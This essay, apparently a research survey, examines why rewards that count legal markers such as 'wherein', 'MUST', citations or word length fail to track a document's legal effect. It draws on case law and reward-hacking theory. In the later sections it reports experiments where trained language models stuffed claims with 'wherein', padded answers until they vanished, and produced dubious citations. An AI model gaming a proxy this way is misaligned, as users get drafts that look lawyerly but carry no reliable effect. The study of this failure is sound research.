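| The same applications at grant | 156 words | 93 to 195 words |

Examination added 45 words on average. Most of these words probably reflect protection the applicant gave up, because applicants have little reason to narrow their claims except to answer an examiner's objection. The increase is therefore good evidence of a link between length and scope. Applications with longer claims were also more likely to succeed. The journal version, *Patent claims and patent scope* (Marco, Sarnoff and deGrazia, 2019), adds that narrower applications had a shorter and less intense examination.

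Marco and colleagues then compared claim length with other signs of a broad or valuable patent. Patents with shorter claims generally belonged to more technology classes, and their owners were more likely to pay every fee needed to keep them in force. Later patents also cited them more often, but this relationship reversed once the researchers also accounted for the number of independent claims. They found no statistically significant link between claim length and whether a patent was among the first in a new subclass.

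Kuhn and Thompson (2019), in *How to Measure and Draw Causal Inferences with Patent Scope*, measured scope by the length of a patent's first claim and found that this agreed with patent attorneys' judgments. The panel was small, with seven attorneys according to the patent law blog Written Description (2017). Kuhn and Thompson also concluded that three older measures of scope (citations by later patents, technology classes and the number of claims) were uninformative or misleading. If they are right, the part of the check by Marco and colleagues that relied on citations and classes loses its value. The growth of claims during examination is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on either measure.

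### Why the average does not settle one claim

The ranges in the table overlap considerably. A quarter of granted claims had 93 words or fewer, while a quarter of the abandoned applications had claims of at least 115 words. Marco and colleagues caution that although adding words to a claim tends to narrow it, the longer of two claims to unrelated inventions is not necessarily narrower.

The growth in claim length during examination also varies by field. In computer networking, the shortest independent claim grew from 108 words to 184. In biotechnology and organic chemistry it grew only from 110 to 121, but applications there lost about 1.5 independent claims on average, compared with 0.25 in networking. Examiners in biotechnology may well have narrowed patents just as much without adding many words.

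As with "shall" in contracts, the correlation between longer claims and narrower scope may not hold once a model is rewarded for length. Applicants often added words in response to an examiner who had found something similar in the prior art. A model rewarded for length could instead add a list of alternatives, a conditional step or a line of praise, none of which reliably narrows a claim.

A made-up valve shows how far the counts can diverge from scope. Valves with a body, a stem and a rubber seal are already known, and the inventor's idea is to make the seal from silicone. Here are three versions of the claim:

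1. "A valve comprising a body, a stem and a seal, wherein the seal is made of silicone."
2. "A valve comprising a body, a stem and a seal made of silicone."
3. "A valve comprising a body, a stem and a seal, wherein the seal gives the valve excellent performance."

| Version | Words | Uses of "wherein" | Literally covers a valve with a rubber seal? | New compared with the known valve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
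| 1 | 17 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 13 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 18 | 1 | Yes, if the clause has no effect | No, if the clause has no effect |

Versions 1 and 2 have the same scope, but a reward that counts "wherein" would score version 1 higher than version 2, and version 3 as high as version 1. Word count is also a poor measure of narrowness, because it ranks version 3 as the narrowest claim when it is probably the broadest and therefore invalid.

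An examiner or a court might instead give the praise some weight and then find it too vague, and Version 3 also fails on that reading. The Federal Circuit did this in *Datamize v. Plumtree* (2005) with a claim that required a computer screen to be "aesthetically pleasing".

An examiner could still reject versions 1 and 2 as obvious if engineers already used silicone seals in similar valves. Version 3 might be valid if the specification clearly defined "excellent performance" as, say, no leaks after 100,000 openings, because applicants can give terms their own meaning. The clause would then impose a real requirement, although its wording, its length and its one "wherein" would be the same.

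## Compliance filings and technical specifications

Most of a compliance filing reports facts or warns about the future, unlike contracts and patent claims, which create rights. The filing's legal effect therefore depends on how well its words match what the company knows. The same sentence can be harmless in February and expose the company to a lawsuit in April if what the company knows has changed.

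### Warnings that protect a forecast

Investors who lose money when a company's forecast fails may sue the company for fraud. Congress worried that fear of these lawsuits was keeping managers from sharing forecasts, so in 1995 it created a "safe harbor" for forward-looking statements, such as predictions of sales. A company can qualify by labelling the forecast as forward-looking and attaching "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could change the result. It is also protected if the forecast was unimportant to investors, or if they cannot prove that the company knew it was false or misleading.

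The Second Circuit considered a typical warning in *Slayton v. American Express* (2010). As Latham & Watkins' *Second Circuit Wades Into the PSLRA Safe Harbor* (2010) recounts, American Express lost $182 million on high-yield debt in the first quarter of 2001. In May it predicted substantially lower losses for the rest of the year, but in July it announced a further loss of $826 million. The company had warned that "potential deterioration in the high-yield sector" could lead to more losses. The judges thought investors could learn from this only that the portfolio would lose money if it deteriorated. American Express had also used identical wording in several filings before and after, while its problems with the debt changed.

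American Express still won, because the investors had not alleged enough to show that its managers knew the forecast was false. The court found it more plausible that the managers had believed it. The warning gave the company no protection, so its defense rested on what its managers believed, which nobody could have learned from the filing.

Judge Rogers (2015) wrote in *In re Harman International Industries, Inc. Securities Litigation* that a warning must be specific to the company, tailored to the forecast, and consistent with the facts at the time. Harman made car audio equipment and portable navigation devices. In April 2007 its chief executive told analysts that a plan to sell 618,000 of the navigation devices by the end of June was "proceeding", although the company had sold only 300,000 in nine months. Investors alleged that Harman had made its existing inventory obsolete by changing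 the design earlier that year.

Harman replied that it had warned investors many times. In its annual report, it had said that new products might fail to win acceptance and that competitors might introduce better designs. Rogers found several of the warnings too general. The more specific ones were misleading if the allegations were true, because Harman had not disclosed that its stock was already obsolete. She quoted an earlier judge's comparison with a hiker who warns a companion about a possible ditch, knowing that the Grand Canyon is a foot away. By September, according to the complaint, Harman had agreed to sell 100,000 devices at $110 below their usual $350 price, and its warnings were still essentially the same. The appeals court was deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue, so it assumed that the investors' account was true.

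As Rogers noted, a company need not name the factor that eventually makes its forecast wrong, provided it has warned of risks of similar significance. A reward that gave points for each risk mentioned would favour long lists, even though a few well-chosen warnings can protect a company better.

American courts have not settled how far a judge should look beyond the text of a company's warnings. The legislative history suggests that courts should not examine the company's state of mind when they assess those warnings. The *Slayton* judges could not see how to decide which risks were important without doing so, and asked Congress for guidance. Harman raised the question with the Supreme Court, which declined to hear the case in February 2016, according to SCOTUSblog's *Harman International Industries, Inc. v. Arkansas Public Employees Retirement System*. If courts ignored what the company knew,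 a reward based on the text would come closer to measuring legal effect. But distinguishing a tailored warning from boilerplate would still require information about the business.

### When "could" becomes misleading

In early 2018 Alphabet, Google's parent company, warned in its annual report that public concern about privacy could harm its reputation. Google then discovered that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed the private data of hundreds of thousands of users to outside developers. Alphabet repeated the warning in its April and July quarterly reports and added that its risk factors had not materially changed. According to Justia's *Rhode Island v. Alphabet, Inc* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed investors to sue over the two quarterly reports, but not over ten other statements. The court's reasoning depended on Alphabet having discovered the bug between the annual report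 and the quarterly ones.

Facebook warned in its annual report filed in February 2017 that improper access to user data "could harm our reputation and adversely affect our business". More than a year earlier, its staff had learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data from millions of users, most of whom had not consented. In *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc* (2023), the judges disagreed about whether the warning was misleading. Judge McKeown, for the majority, held that investors could sue because Facebook had presented improper access as purely hypothetical when it had already happened. Judge Bumatay, dissenting on this point, read the sentence as a warning about damage to the business. In his view, Facebook had not claimed to be free of breaches, and the investors had not shown that it knew of any damage to its reputation when it filed the report.

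Bumatay's reading is grammatically natural, since "could" governs "harm". McKeown instead asked what impression the sentence would leave on an investor who did not know about Cambridge Analytica. Even a program that parsed the sentence perfectly could not choose between the two judges' approaches.

McKeown contrasted Facebook's warning with an earlier case in which the safe harbour protected Twitter even though it had not disclosed the impact of a known software bug. Twitter had told investors that it would improve an advertising product gradually over several quarters and was "not there yet", which was consistent with the problems it already had.

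The result may also depend on where investors sue. In its Supreme Court petition in *Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank* (2024), Facebook described a three-way split among federal appeals courts, though it had an interest in making the split look wide. It said that the Sixth Circuit does not require companies to disclose that a listed risk has already occurred, that six other circuits require it if the company knows the event will harm its business, and that the Ninth Circuit's stricter approach is an outlier. The Supreme Court heard argument but dismissed the case in November 2024 without ruling on the question.

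The lawsuit therefore went back to the trial court, where Facebook argued that it would make no sense to deceive the public through risk factors buried in a long filing drafted by lawyers. The judge answered in *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (Northern District of California, 2026) that these filings are meant to inform the market. The judge let the claim over the risk factors continue, but only as it concerns Cambridge Analytica's original acquisition of the data. No court has yet decided whether Facebook committed fraud.

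Lawyers responded to the Alphabet ruling within a week by proposing more standard wording. Mondaq's *Derisking Your Risk Disclosures* advised companies to consider a disclaimer stating that mentioning a risk does not imply that it has yet to materialise. The disclaimer might help, because it contradicts the impression that troubled McKeown. But if every company adds it, whether or not anything has gone wrong, it gives investors no information about any particular company, which is the usual reason boilerplate fails. The article also advised companies not to report "no material changes" after a listed risk has materialised, which requires drafters to find out what has happened.

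### Prescribed content and true content

Checking for presence works much better when a law prescribes what a document must contain. Under Australia's Modern Slavery Act, for example, companies publish statements about forced labour in their operations and supply chains. The Act requires a signature, which a program can detect. It also requires a company to describe what it has done about the risks. A program can find sentences on that topic, but verifying that the company did those things requires evidence about its factories and suppliers.

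*AIMS.au* (2025), by Bora and colleagues, introduced a dataset for finding the information the Act requires in statements that Australian companies published between 2019 and 2023. Hired workers and the researchers labelled individual sentences by whether they were relevant to each of the Act's reporting criteria. Models trained on these labels outperformed general models given only instructions. The labels record whether a sentence addresses a requirement, and nobody visited suppliers to check whether the sentences were true.

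Even this limited task requires more than spotting phrases. *Judging by the Rules* (2025) used the same 5,731 annotated statements to train models on two simple criteria, such as the signature, and seven complex ones. For the criterion on reducing risk, a sentence has to describe concrete steps, so "We take modern slavery extremely seriously" should not count. The model received each sentence with the surrounding text and a set of rules that experts had written from the Act, and had to answer yes or no and justify the answer from the rules. This design guards against empty phrases, but a detailed description of an invented supplier audit could still get a yes.

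*AIMSCheck* (2025) tested whether models trained on Australian statements also worked on British and Canadian ones. An expert applied the Australian guidelines to 50 statements from each of the two countries (2,807 British sentences and 3,658 Canadian ones). The models transferred well, which suggests that companies in all three countries describe these subjects similarly. However, the test was fairly small, and the researchers excluded statements longer than 200 sentences.

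Similar language can still have different legal effects. Most of the topics are mandatory in Australia but only suggested in the United Kingdom. A British company that has done nothing about slavery in its supply chain can comply with the UK Act by saying so in two lines, with the required approval and signature. A ten-page statement describing audits that never took place arguably does not comply, because any steps it describes must be ones the company has taken. A reward for relevant sentences would still score the ten pages much higher. The two-line statement would not comply in Australia, because it leaves out most of the mandatory content.

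The European Union's data protection law requires a privacy notice to give the organisation's contact details, its purposes for using personal data, and how long it will keep the data or how it decides that period. Checking for each item is useful because a missing one is a real defect. But the check can't show whether the organisation deletes the data on time, which depends on its computers.

Researchers can sometimes check a privacy policy against the app it describes. Zimmeck and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Analysis of Privacy Requirements for Mobile Apps*, used one program to classify sentences in privacy policies and another to examine the apps' code. Among 9,050 Android apps with a policy, they found that 41% could be collecting location data, and 17% sharing it with others, without disclosing this. These are possible violations, since an app may contain code that never runs and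 a classifier can misread a policy. Because the method also examines the app, it can give two identical policies different results. A reward for drafting privacy notices could use the same comparison if the model's developer had access to the app.

### Requirement words in technical documents

A technical specification, unlike the specification in a patent, lists what a product or system must do. Engineers have tried harder than lawyers to define precisely the words they use to state requirements. The best-known attempt comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards in a numbered series called RFCs.

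RFC 2119, written by Scott Bradner in 1997, defines keywords for stating requirements. "MUST", "REQUIRED" and "SHALL" all mean an absolute requirement. "SHOULD" means that an instruction can be set aside for good reasons, but only after weighing the consequences. "MAY" means that something is optional.

These definitions apply only in a document that adopts them, normally through a standard sentence near the beginning. Authors disagreed about whether a lower-case "must" had the same meaning, so Barry Leiba settled the question in 2017 with RFC 8174. Its updated sentence says the keywords have their defined meanings "when, and only when, they appear in all capitals". If an engineer writes "The server MUST encrypt the file" in a document without the adopting sentence, readers have to interpret "MUST" using ordinary English and the rest of the document.

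A simple program can check for the adopting sentence and the capitals, so it can often identify the strength of a requirement correctly. Counting the keywords is much less useful. Bradner told authors to use them sparingly, and only where a requirement was needed for systems to work together or to prevent harm. Rewarding a model for each "MUST" would encourage it to turn harmless implementation choices into absolute requirements. Leiba added that text can set a requirement without the keywords, so a sentence such as "The server encrypts the file before sending it" could set one and earn nothing.

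A capitalised "MUST" does not create a legal duty on its own. Internet standards are generally voluntary, and a company can ignore one unless a law, regulator or customer requires it to comply. If a supplier promises in a contract that its software will conform to a particular RFC, failing to meet a "MUST" may be a breach. It is less clear whether a supplier breaches the contract if it meets every "MUST" but departs from a "SHOULD" without a good reason.

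In the 1990s, NASA built the Automated Requirement Measurement tool (ARM), which came close to a marker-counting reward, although it was meant for human writers. *Automated Analysis of Requirement Specifications* (Wilson, Rosenberg and Hyatt, 1997) describes the tool. ARM counted imperatives such as "shall" and "must", words that offered a choice, such as "may", and weak phrases such as "adequate", "as appropriate" and "if practical". It also measured the document's size, structure and readability. Its developers applied it to dozens of NASA specifications so that a project manager could see whether a new document had unusually many weak phrases.

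Some of these counts have good reasons behind them. A tester cannot measure "The pump shall provide adequate pressure", and the weak-phrase count would flag it. "The relief valve shall open at 300 kilopascals" would pass because it has one imperative and a precise number. But if the tank bursts at 250 kilopascals, the second requirement is far more dangerous than the first. ARM was designed to examine how engineers expressed requirements and could not check whether the requirements were right.

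Wilson and colleagues compared documents with one another and did not show that better counts led to fewer defects in the finished systems. Later research has mostly tested such tools against the judgment of reviewers. *Rapid Quality Assurance with Requirements Smells* (Femmer and colleagues, 2017) describes a more sophisticated detector for vague or otherwise suspicious wording. On average, reviewers judged about 59% of the passages it flagged to be problems, and it found about 82% of the problems they had identified, though both figures varied widely. That is good enough to help a reviewer find passages worth rereading. The figures do not show how many flagged passages would have caused a defect, since programmers often resolve a vague requirement by asking the person who wrote it.

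### How people write when a formula scores them

ARM's users wanted better specifications and had little reason to fool the tool. Insurers have had a stronger incentive, because many American states require policies to achieve a minimum readability score. The usual measure is the Flesch reading ease formula,

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word),

where a higher score means easier text. A model law for life and health insurance, on which many states based their rules, sets the minimum at 40.

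The same model law counts any group of words ending in a full stop, colon or semicolon as a sentence. A 40-word sentence that averages 1.5 syllables a word scores 39.3 and fails. If the insurer replaces a comma in the middle with a semicolon, it counts as two 20-word sentences and the score rises to 59.6, although the words and the cover are the same. Insurers can also exclude medical terms, words that the policy defines and language that the law requires from the score, and these may be the parts that policyholders find hardest.

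Higher scores in policies approved under these laws could therefore come from clearer drafting, punctuation or what the insurer left out of the calculation. Shorter sentences may not help much either. Duffy and Kabance (1982), in *Testing a Readable Writing Approach to Text Revision*, gave US Navy recruits passages rewritten with more common words and shorter sentences. The changes improved the readability scores but did little for comprehension. The result may not fully apply to policyholders making a claim, since the recruits were taking a test. Even so, the formula was designed to predict how hard existing texts are, which does not make it a good guide to rewriting them.

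There is evidence that listed companies try to write their filings to suit algorithms, although nobody requires them to. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang, Yang and Zhang (2023) studied annual and quarterly reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They used the Commission's download records to estimate how many of a company's readers were programs, treating an internet address as a machine if it downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in a day. Machine downloads rose from about 360,000 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, when they made up more than three-quarters of all downloads.

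Investment firms use such programs partly to judge the tone of a filing by counting negative words. Many once relied on a general-purpose list from Harvard, which treats words such as "tax" and "liability" as negative although they are routine in accounts. In 2011 Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list designed for finance, and Cao and colleagues used its publication as a natural experiment. If companies were writing for machines, those with many machine readers should have started to avoid the words on the new list, but not words that only the Harvard list treated as negative.

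Cao and colleagues found that after 2011, companies with more machine readers reduced their use of words on the new finance list relative to words on the Harvard list, a difference that had not existed before. General optimism is an unlikely explanation, since a cheerful manager would presumably cut negative words from both lists. These companies' finances may instead have improved more than others' during the recovery from the 2008 crisis. Because the finance list is better at identifying real trouble, its words would then have declined faster even if no company was trying to influence machines. Cao and colleagues accounted for differences in company characteristics and found a further response after the language model BERT appeared in 2018, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

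The study measured wording, so it cannot show that the filings became less accurate. A manager who replaces "loss" with a milder word may still report the same figure in the accounts. Cao and colleagues also found a weaker effect among companies at greater risk of lawsuits, for which sounding too positive could be expensive. Managers seem to have weighed a better score against the legal risk. If a model were trained only on the score, that risk would not limit its wording.

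## What happened when models were trained on word counts

The argument against marker-counting rewards has three premises:

1. A marker count depends only on the text.
2. The legal effect of a text depends on its context as well.
3. Training makes high-scoring texts more likely, whatever earned them the score.

The same text can therefore earn the same reward in two situations where it has opposite effects, as the promise not to join a competitor does in California and Florida. This alone shows only that the reward is incomplete, which a developer could accept if the model kept drafting much as before.

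Training turns the gap into a problem. A model drafting a claim to a valve needs facts about both the valve and earlier ones to write a "wherein" clause that distinguishes them. "Wherein the valve is a valve" requires no facts and earns the same point. Because a model can write such an empty clause for any invention, training will tend to make it add markers wherever they are easy to write, whether or not they have any legal effect.

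The argument is weaker for wording such as "merchantability", which has nearly the same effect in most contracts between American businesses. It also doesn't predict how fast a model's drafts will get worse, or whether they will improve first.

### Whether a rough correlation is enough

A developer could argue that competent drafts usually contain the conventional markers, so rewarding them slightly should do more good than harm. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example that helps show why this is partly right. A model can write three texts, whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and it writes them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. The reward mixes quality with an irrelevant feature that is strongest in the rare, bad text, so the three rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Over the model's ordinary output, reward and quality have a correlation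 of about 0.88 because the bad text hardly ever appears, but that text has the highest reward.

The example stops there, but a standard formula gives the ideal result of training with a penalty for drifting from the original model. Each text's probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β), where r is the text's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. A smaller β lets the model drift further from the original.

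| Drift penalty β | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| No penalty | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Light training improves quality from 0.74 to 0.86 before it falls. The reward rises throughout, and the entire drop in quality happens while the reward rises only from 0.619 to 0.640.

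*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking by this pattern. The proxy correlates with the true reward on the original model's behaviour, but training on the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. One example is a traffic simulator that rewards a few self-driving cars for the average speed of all vehicles. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while everyone on the ramps waited.

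They also prove a limit on how badly training can go:

gain in quality ≥ (1/ρ) × [gain in reward − √((1 − ρ²) × D)].

Here ρ is the correlation before training, D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the model's output has moved from the original, and both gains are in standard deviations. In the three-text example, the formula guarantees an improvement at β = 0.01 but not at 0.005. Under the formula, a weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty, and a correlation of 0.5 needs one about twice as strong as a correlation of 0.9 does.

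To apply this to legal drafting, a developer would need to estimate ρ by asking lawyers to judge the legal effect of a sample of drafts in their contexts. That is much less work than having them judge every text in training, so a modest form of the developer's reply still holds. Choosing the penalty by guesswork would be risky, though. Laidlaw and colleagues tested a language model, using a larger reward model's score in place of the true reward. Training with the best penalty they tried raised the score only slightly, from 16.37 to 16.94, while training with no penalty lowered it to 9.16.

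Training a model on a proxy reward does not always make the true reward fall. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested many pairs of true and proxy rewards in small artificial environments, and saw the true reward rise and then fall in 19.3% of their experiments. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every text too high by the same amount, which is harmless because the proxy still ranks the texts correctly. Errors are dangerous when they favour texts the model can easily produce. A marker count has this kind of error, because it overrates texts stuffed with markers, which any language model can write.

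### Paying a model to write "wherein"

The InstructPatentGPT experiments (Lee, *Artificial Intelligence and Law*, May 2024) appear to be the closest published test of a marker-counting reward on legal drafting. The model, PatentGPT-J-6B, had six billion parameters and was trained only on patents. It was small enough to train on a single consumer graphics card, and current models write far better patent claims. The results are therefore a poor guide to how a modern model's text would read, but the same reward rules would give any model the same incentives.

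Lee began by training the model further on the first claim of each document in a USPTO collection of patents and applications about artificial intelligence. Separate versions covered eight fields, including machine learning (61,136 claims) and language processing (57,629). Each version received the opening words of a real claim and wrote the rest. Lee then used PPO to adjust the model to raise a score computed by a few lines of code.

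The first experiment rewarded length up to a limit of M characters. A claim that did not finish within the limit scored 0. Any other claim scored

r = 1 + L/M,

where L is the number of characters the model wrote. Lee set M at 512 in one run and 1,024 in another. Although longer claims score higher, the average length fell in both runs, because a claim that overshoots the limit loses everything. The model learned to finish in time.

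The second experiment used a marker-counting reward in nearly its simplest form:

r = n(wherein) + n(whereby) + n(where) + n(when).

Lee reasoned that these terms narrow a claim and that examiners are more likely to allow narrower claims. The code searches for each word followed by a space, so "somewhere" also earns a point. "When" earns as much as "wherein", although adding a "when" condition can make a method claim broader. Lee knew that the effect of "wherein" varies, and discussed the dispute over Allergan's eye drops. Lee also wrote that a good claim should have neither too many limiting terms nor too few. The experiment was only meant to test whether training could control the number of such terms.

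The count rose steadily over 2,500 training steps in the machine-learning version. In the language-processing version, the average count passed 50 and then fell. Lee printed five sample claims from these runs and gave a first impression of each.

| Version | Training step | Limiting terms | Lee's impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 7 | 3 | Favourable |
| Machine learning | 2,138 | 12 | Unfavourable |
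| Language processing | 454 | 3 | Favourable |
| Language processing | 3,699 | 173 | Unfavourable |
| Language processing | 4,500 | 0 | Unfavourable |

The claim with 173 limiting terms consists almost entirely of the word "wherein" repeated, with stray fragments such as "satellite" in between. By step 4,500 the model was producing a long run of repeated symbols. Lee calls this collapse "perplexing". Over-optimisation explains why the claims got worse up to step 3,699, while the score was rising, but not why the score then fell to zero. Perhaps the updates had pushed the model so far from ordinary text that training became unstable.

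The third experiment combined the two rules, leaving out "when". A claim that did not finish within 1,024 characters scored 0, and any other claim scored

r = 1 + L/1,024 + m,

where m is the number of limiting terms. A claim of 1,000 characters with one "wherein" scores 1 + 0.98 + 1 = 2.98. A claim of 600 characters with twelve scores 1 + 0.59 + 12 = 13.59. Length can never add more than one point in total, and a single "where" adds that much by itself, so length hardly matters except as a limit. Under this rule the best possible "claim" is the word "where" repeated 168 times, which scores 170.

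Lee trained all eight versions on this reward for 10,000 steps each. The claims stayed within the limit, but the number of limiting terms grew, and the models broke down again after long training.

### Reading the claims

The samples from before the collapse are more informative than the 173-term one, because a reader can ask what each marker does.

The claim generated at step 7 describes a speech recognition method. One "wherein" clause requires the first recognition pass to come before the second, which may narrow the claim a little. The same clause then repeats an earlier requirement that the first pass use the first recognition model. The real patent covered using the results of the first pass to build a new language model. The generated claim leaves this out, so it would protect the wrong invention even if an examiner allowed it. The prompt contained only the opening words of the claim,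 which did not describe that feature. The reward also explains little of this sample's quality, because seven steps of training would hardly have changed the model.

The claim from step 454 is about subtitles. One of its three "wherein" clauses states that the hardware "can" fetch several subtitle materials in parallel, which arguably describes an ability rather than a requirement. The original patent protected a way of cropping subtitles, but the generated claim doesn't mention cropping.

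By step 2,138, the model was using "wherein" ten times in one claim, and "where" and "when" once each. The "where" clause defines a symbol, *m*, that appears nowhere else. Another clause refers to "the plurality of risk parameters" although the claim has introduced none, which breaks the rule on antecedent basis. A third relies on an "unacceptably high" threshold without defining what would be acceptable. An examiner would very probably reject this claim as indefinite, but it earned four times the reward of the claim from step 7.

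A cap would have prevented the worst repetition. But if Lee had rewarded at most three limiting terms, the claims from steps 7, 454 and 2,138 would have tied for the top score. The developer would then have had no reason to prefer the readable claims or one that covered the right invention.

The length reward could also give a high score to a flawed claim. One claim from the first experiment scored 1.91 out of 2 even though it introduces "a morpheme frequency-based acoustic feature" and later refers to "the morhythm frequency-based acoustic feature", a term with no antecedent and no apparent meaning.

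Lee warns that the quality of the generated claims needs significant improvement, and that judging it properly would take patent practitioners a lot of work. No examiner or attorney assessed the claims, so the experiments measured their length, limiting terms and reward, but not their scope or validity.

### Citations, legalese and length

Unlike Lee, Sahoo and Shenk had an answer key. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on 476 questions from LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tests. The questions came from 16 tasks with yes-or-no answers, such as whether a piece of evidence is hearsay or whether a court has jurisdiction over a defendant. They instructed the model to analyse the scenario and finish with its answer on a fixed line.

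The reward was

r = 1.0c + 0.7j + 0.3w,

where c, j and w stand for the number of citations, legalese terms and words. Each is measured in standard deviations from the original model's average, up to a maximum of three in either direction. Sahoo and Shenk recorded whether the answers were correct, but this had no influence on training. They then tested the model on 320 other questions from the same tasks.

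| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, as a share of all questions | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| Questions answered in the required form | 0.900 | 0.109 |
| Correct answers, as a share of those given | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Citations per text | 0.056 | 0.609 |
| Legalese terms per text | 0.094 | 1.075 |
| Words per text | 107 | 193 |

The model produced more of everything it was rewarded for and nearly stopped answering. The fall in accuracy came entirely from missing answers, which count as wrong. The model gave only about 35 answers, and about 23 of them were right. That share is slightly higher than before, but with so few answers the true figure could be from 49% to 79%. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy among the answers given fell, although the trained model answered only five of them.

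The original model answered half of the yes-or-no questions correctly, no better than chance. The test can therefore show little about whether training damaged the model's legal reasoning, though it can show that the model stopped following the instructions.

Neither Lee nor Sahoo and Shenk measured the legal effect of a finished document. A yes-or-no question about hearsay is useful for research because it has a known answer, but answering it is a different task from drafting a contract that protects the client in a dispute.

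### Why the answers disappeared

Probably the most important detail of the experiment is that Sahoo and Shenk stopped every text at 256 tokens (words or word fragments). The average length rose during training from 136 tokens to about 250, and ended at exactly 256. The length reward favored longer texts up to about 308 words, but 256 tokens held only about 193 words on average. The answer had to come last, so a model that filled the available space had no room left for it.

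This leaves two explanations. The model may have learned to avoid committing itself, or the limit may have cut it off while it was still working toward an answer. Running the trained model again with a higher limit would help to show which is right, but Sahoo and Shenk leave that for future work. They described the failure as "strategic" in an earlier workshop abstract but are more cautious in the full paper.

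The paper also contains a proposition that never answering is optimal under this kind of reward. The proposition assumes that a text can have the same number of citations, legalese terms and words with or without an answer. Under this assumption, a model that never answers scores at least as well as any model whose texts have the same average features, and strictly better than a model that sometimes gives short answers.

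The proof is correct but establishes less than the word "optimal" suggests. Including an answer doesn't affect the reward, so a long text that ends with "Answer: Yes" scores the same as an equally long text that doesn't. The strict advantage comes from length. A tie doesn't favour leaving out the answer, and the training also penalised drift from an original model that answered 90% of the time. Something else must have caused the omissions, and the token limit is the obvious candidate. Once a text reaches the limit, the answer line takes up space that could hold another citation.

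If that is right, a larger limit or an instruction to answer first might have prevented most of the collapse. The model would still have padded its texts, because padding would still have raised its reward.

The experiment is also relevant to the case for light training. Sahoo and Shenk tested the model on the 84 questions at three points early in the run. Accuracy was 50% after 15 of the 476 steps, 44% after 30 and 33% after 45. By the usual measure, the model had barely changed from the original. Some of the fall could be chance, since it amounts to 14 questions, but there is no sign of the early improvement a developer would hope for. Sahoo and Shenk trained the model only once, with one random seed and one set of weights, so accuracy might fall faster or more slowly in another run.

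### Measures meant to catch the problem

Sahoo and Shenk proposed several warning signs that a developer could monitor. Their *Confidence Theater Score* rates how lawyerly a text looks on a scale from 0 to 1, using the same three features as the reward, but it mostly measures length. In one example, the original model gave the correct answer in two words and scored 0.445. The trained model wrote 203 words on the same question, with no citations, no legalese and no answer, and scored 0.988. After training, nearly every text scored close to 1, so the score could no longer be used to distinguish good texts from bad ones. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a warning sign must not use the same features as the reward.

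The *Citation Plausibility Rate* measures whether citations have a believable form. A case name passes if each party's name has at least three letters. The program found 12 case names in the trained model's texts on the 84 questions, and all 12 passed. "Boxx v. Long" appeared five times, and "Bowers v. Hardy" looks like a corruption of the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. Others may be genuine cases with shortened names, because the program kept only one word per party. "Shoe v. Washington", for example, is probably *International Shoe v. Washington*, a landmark decision on jurisdiction. Nobody looked the names up in a case database, so the number of invented cases is unknown.

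This audit replaces the workshop abstract's more alarming figure, that 89.3% of the citations were structurally implausible. That figure seems to come from subtracting the average plausibility rate, 0.107, from 1. But the average counts every text without a recognisable citation as zero, so most of the supposed failures were probably texts with no citations.

The *Regret Gap* compares the increase in reward with the increase in correct answers:

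gap = gain in reward − α × gain in correctness.

The program estimates α from the first tenth of training, assuming that reward and correctness move together during that time. That assumption failed in this run because accuracy was already falling in the first 45 steps, so the final gap of 1.10 is hard to interpret. A simpler measure, the correlation between reward and correctness over recent texts, ended at −0.02, so a higher reward no longer went with a better answer.

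Calculating the correlation and the Regret Gap requires the answer key. A developer training a model to write contracts would need an equivalent, such as lawyers' judgments of what a sample of the contracts would do.

### Attempts to repair the reward

One repair Sahoo and Shenk suggest is adding points for a correct answer. A small bonus would encourage a model to answer at the end of a long text, but a short correct answer would still score less than a typical text. "Answer: Yes" on its own scores about −1.1, while the average text in the second half of training scored about 1.0, so the bonus would have to exceed roughly 2 points.

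A penalty for leaving out the answer would be simpler because it requires no answer key. Sahoo and Shenk estimate that 0.5 points would be enough, combined with putting the answer first and ending the length reward before the text reaches its limit. A similar penalty would stop a drafting model from omitting a required clause, but it would not apply if the model included a clause with the wrong effect.

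Limits on length have helped outside law. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a model trained to name the emotions in a video clip. Its reward ignored synonyms, so a longer list was more likely to include the right word without penalty, and the model wrote long lists. The researchers then reduced the reward for lists longer than the reference answer. A contract has no such reference length, since the number of conditions it needs depends on the deal.

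The third suggestion is to count only citations that exist in a case database. This removes the reward for inventing cases, but Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, found that a model can exploit a reward for genuine citations too. They trained a model on Chinese legal questions, rewarding it for correct results and for the share of its statute citations that matched the name, number and wording of a real provision.

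| Measure | Before this training | With the citation reward always on |
|---|---|---|
| Share of citations that were genuine (the reward) | 0.542 | 0.934 |
| Score for applying the right provisions | 0.667 | 0.669 |
| Citations per answer | 3.18 | 12.46 |
| Mentions of each correct and relevant statute | 1.21 | 4.87 |

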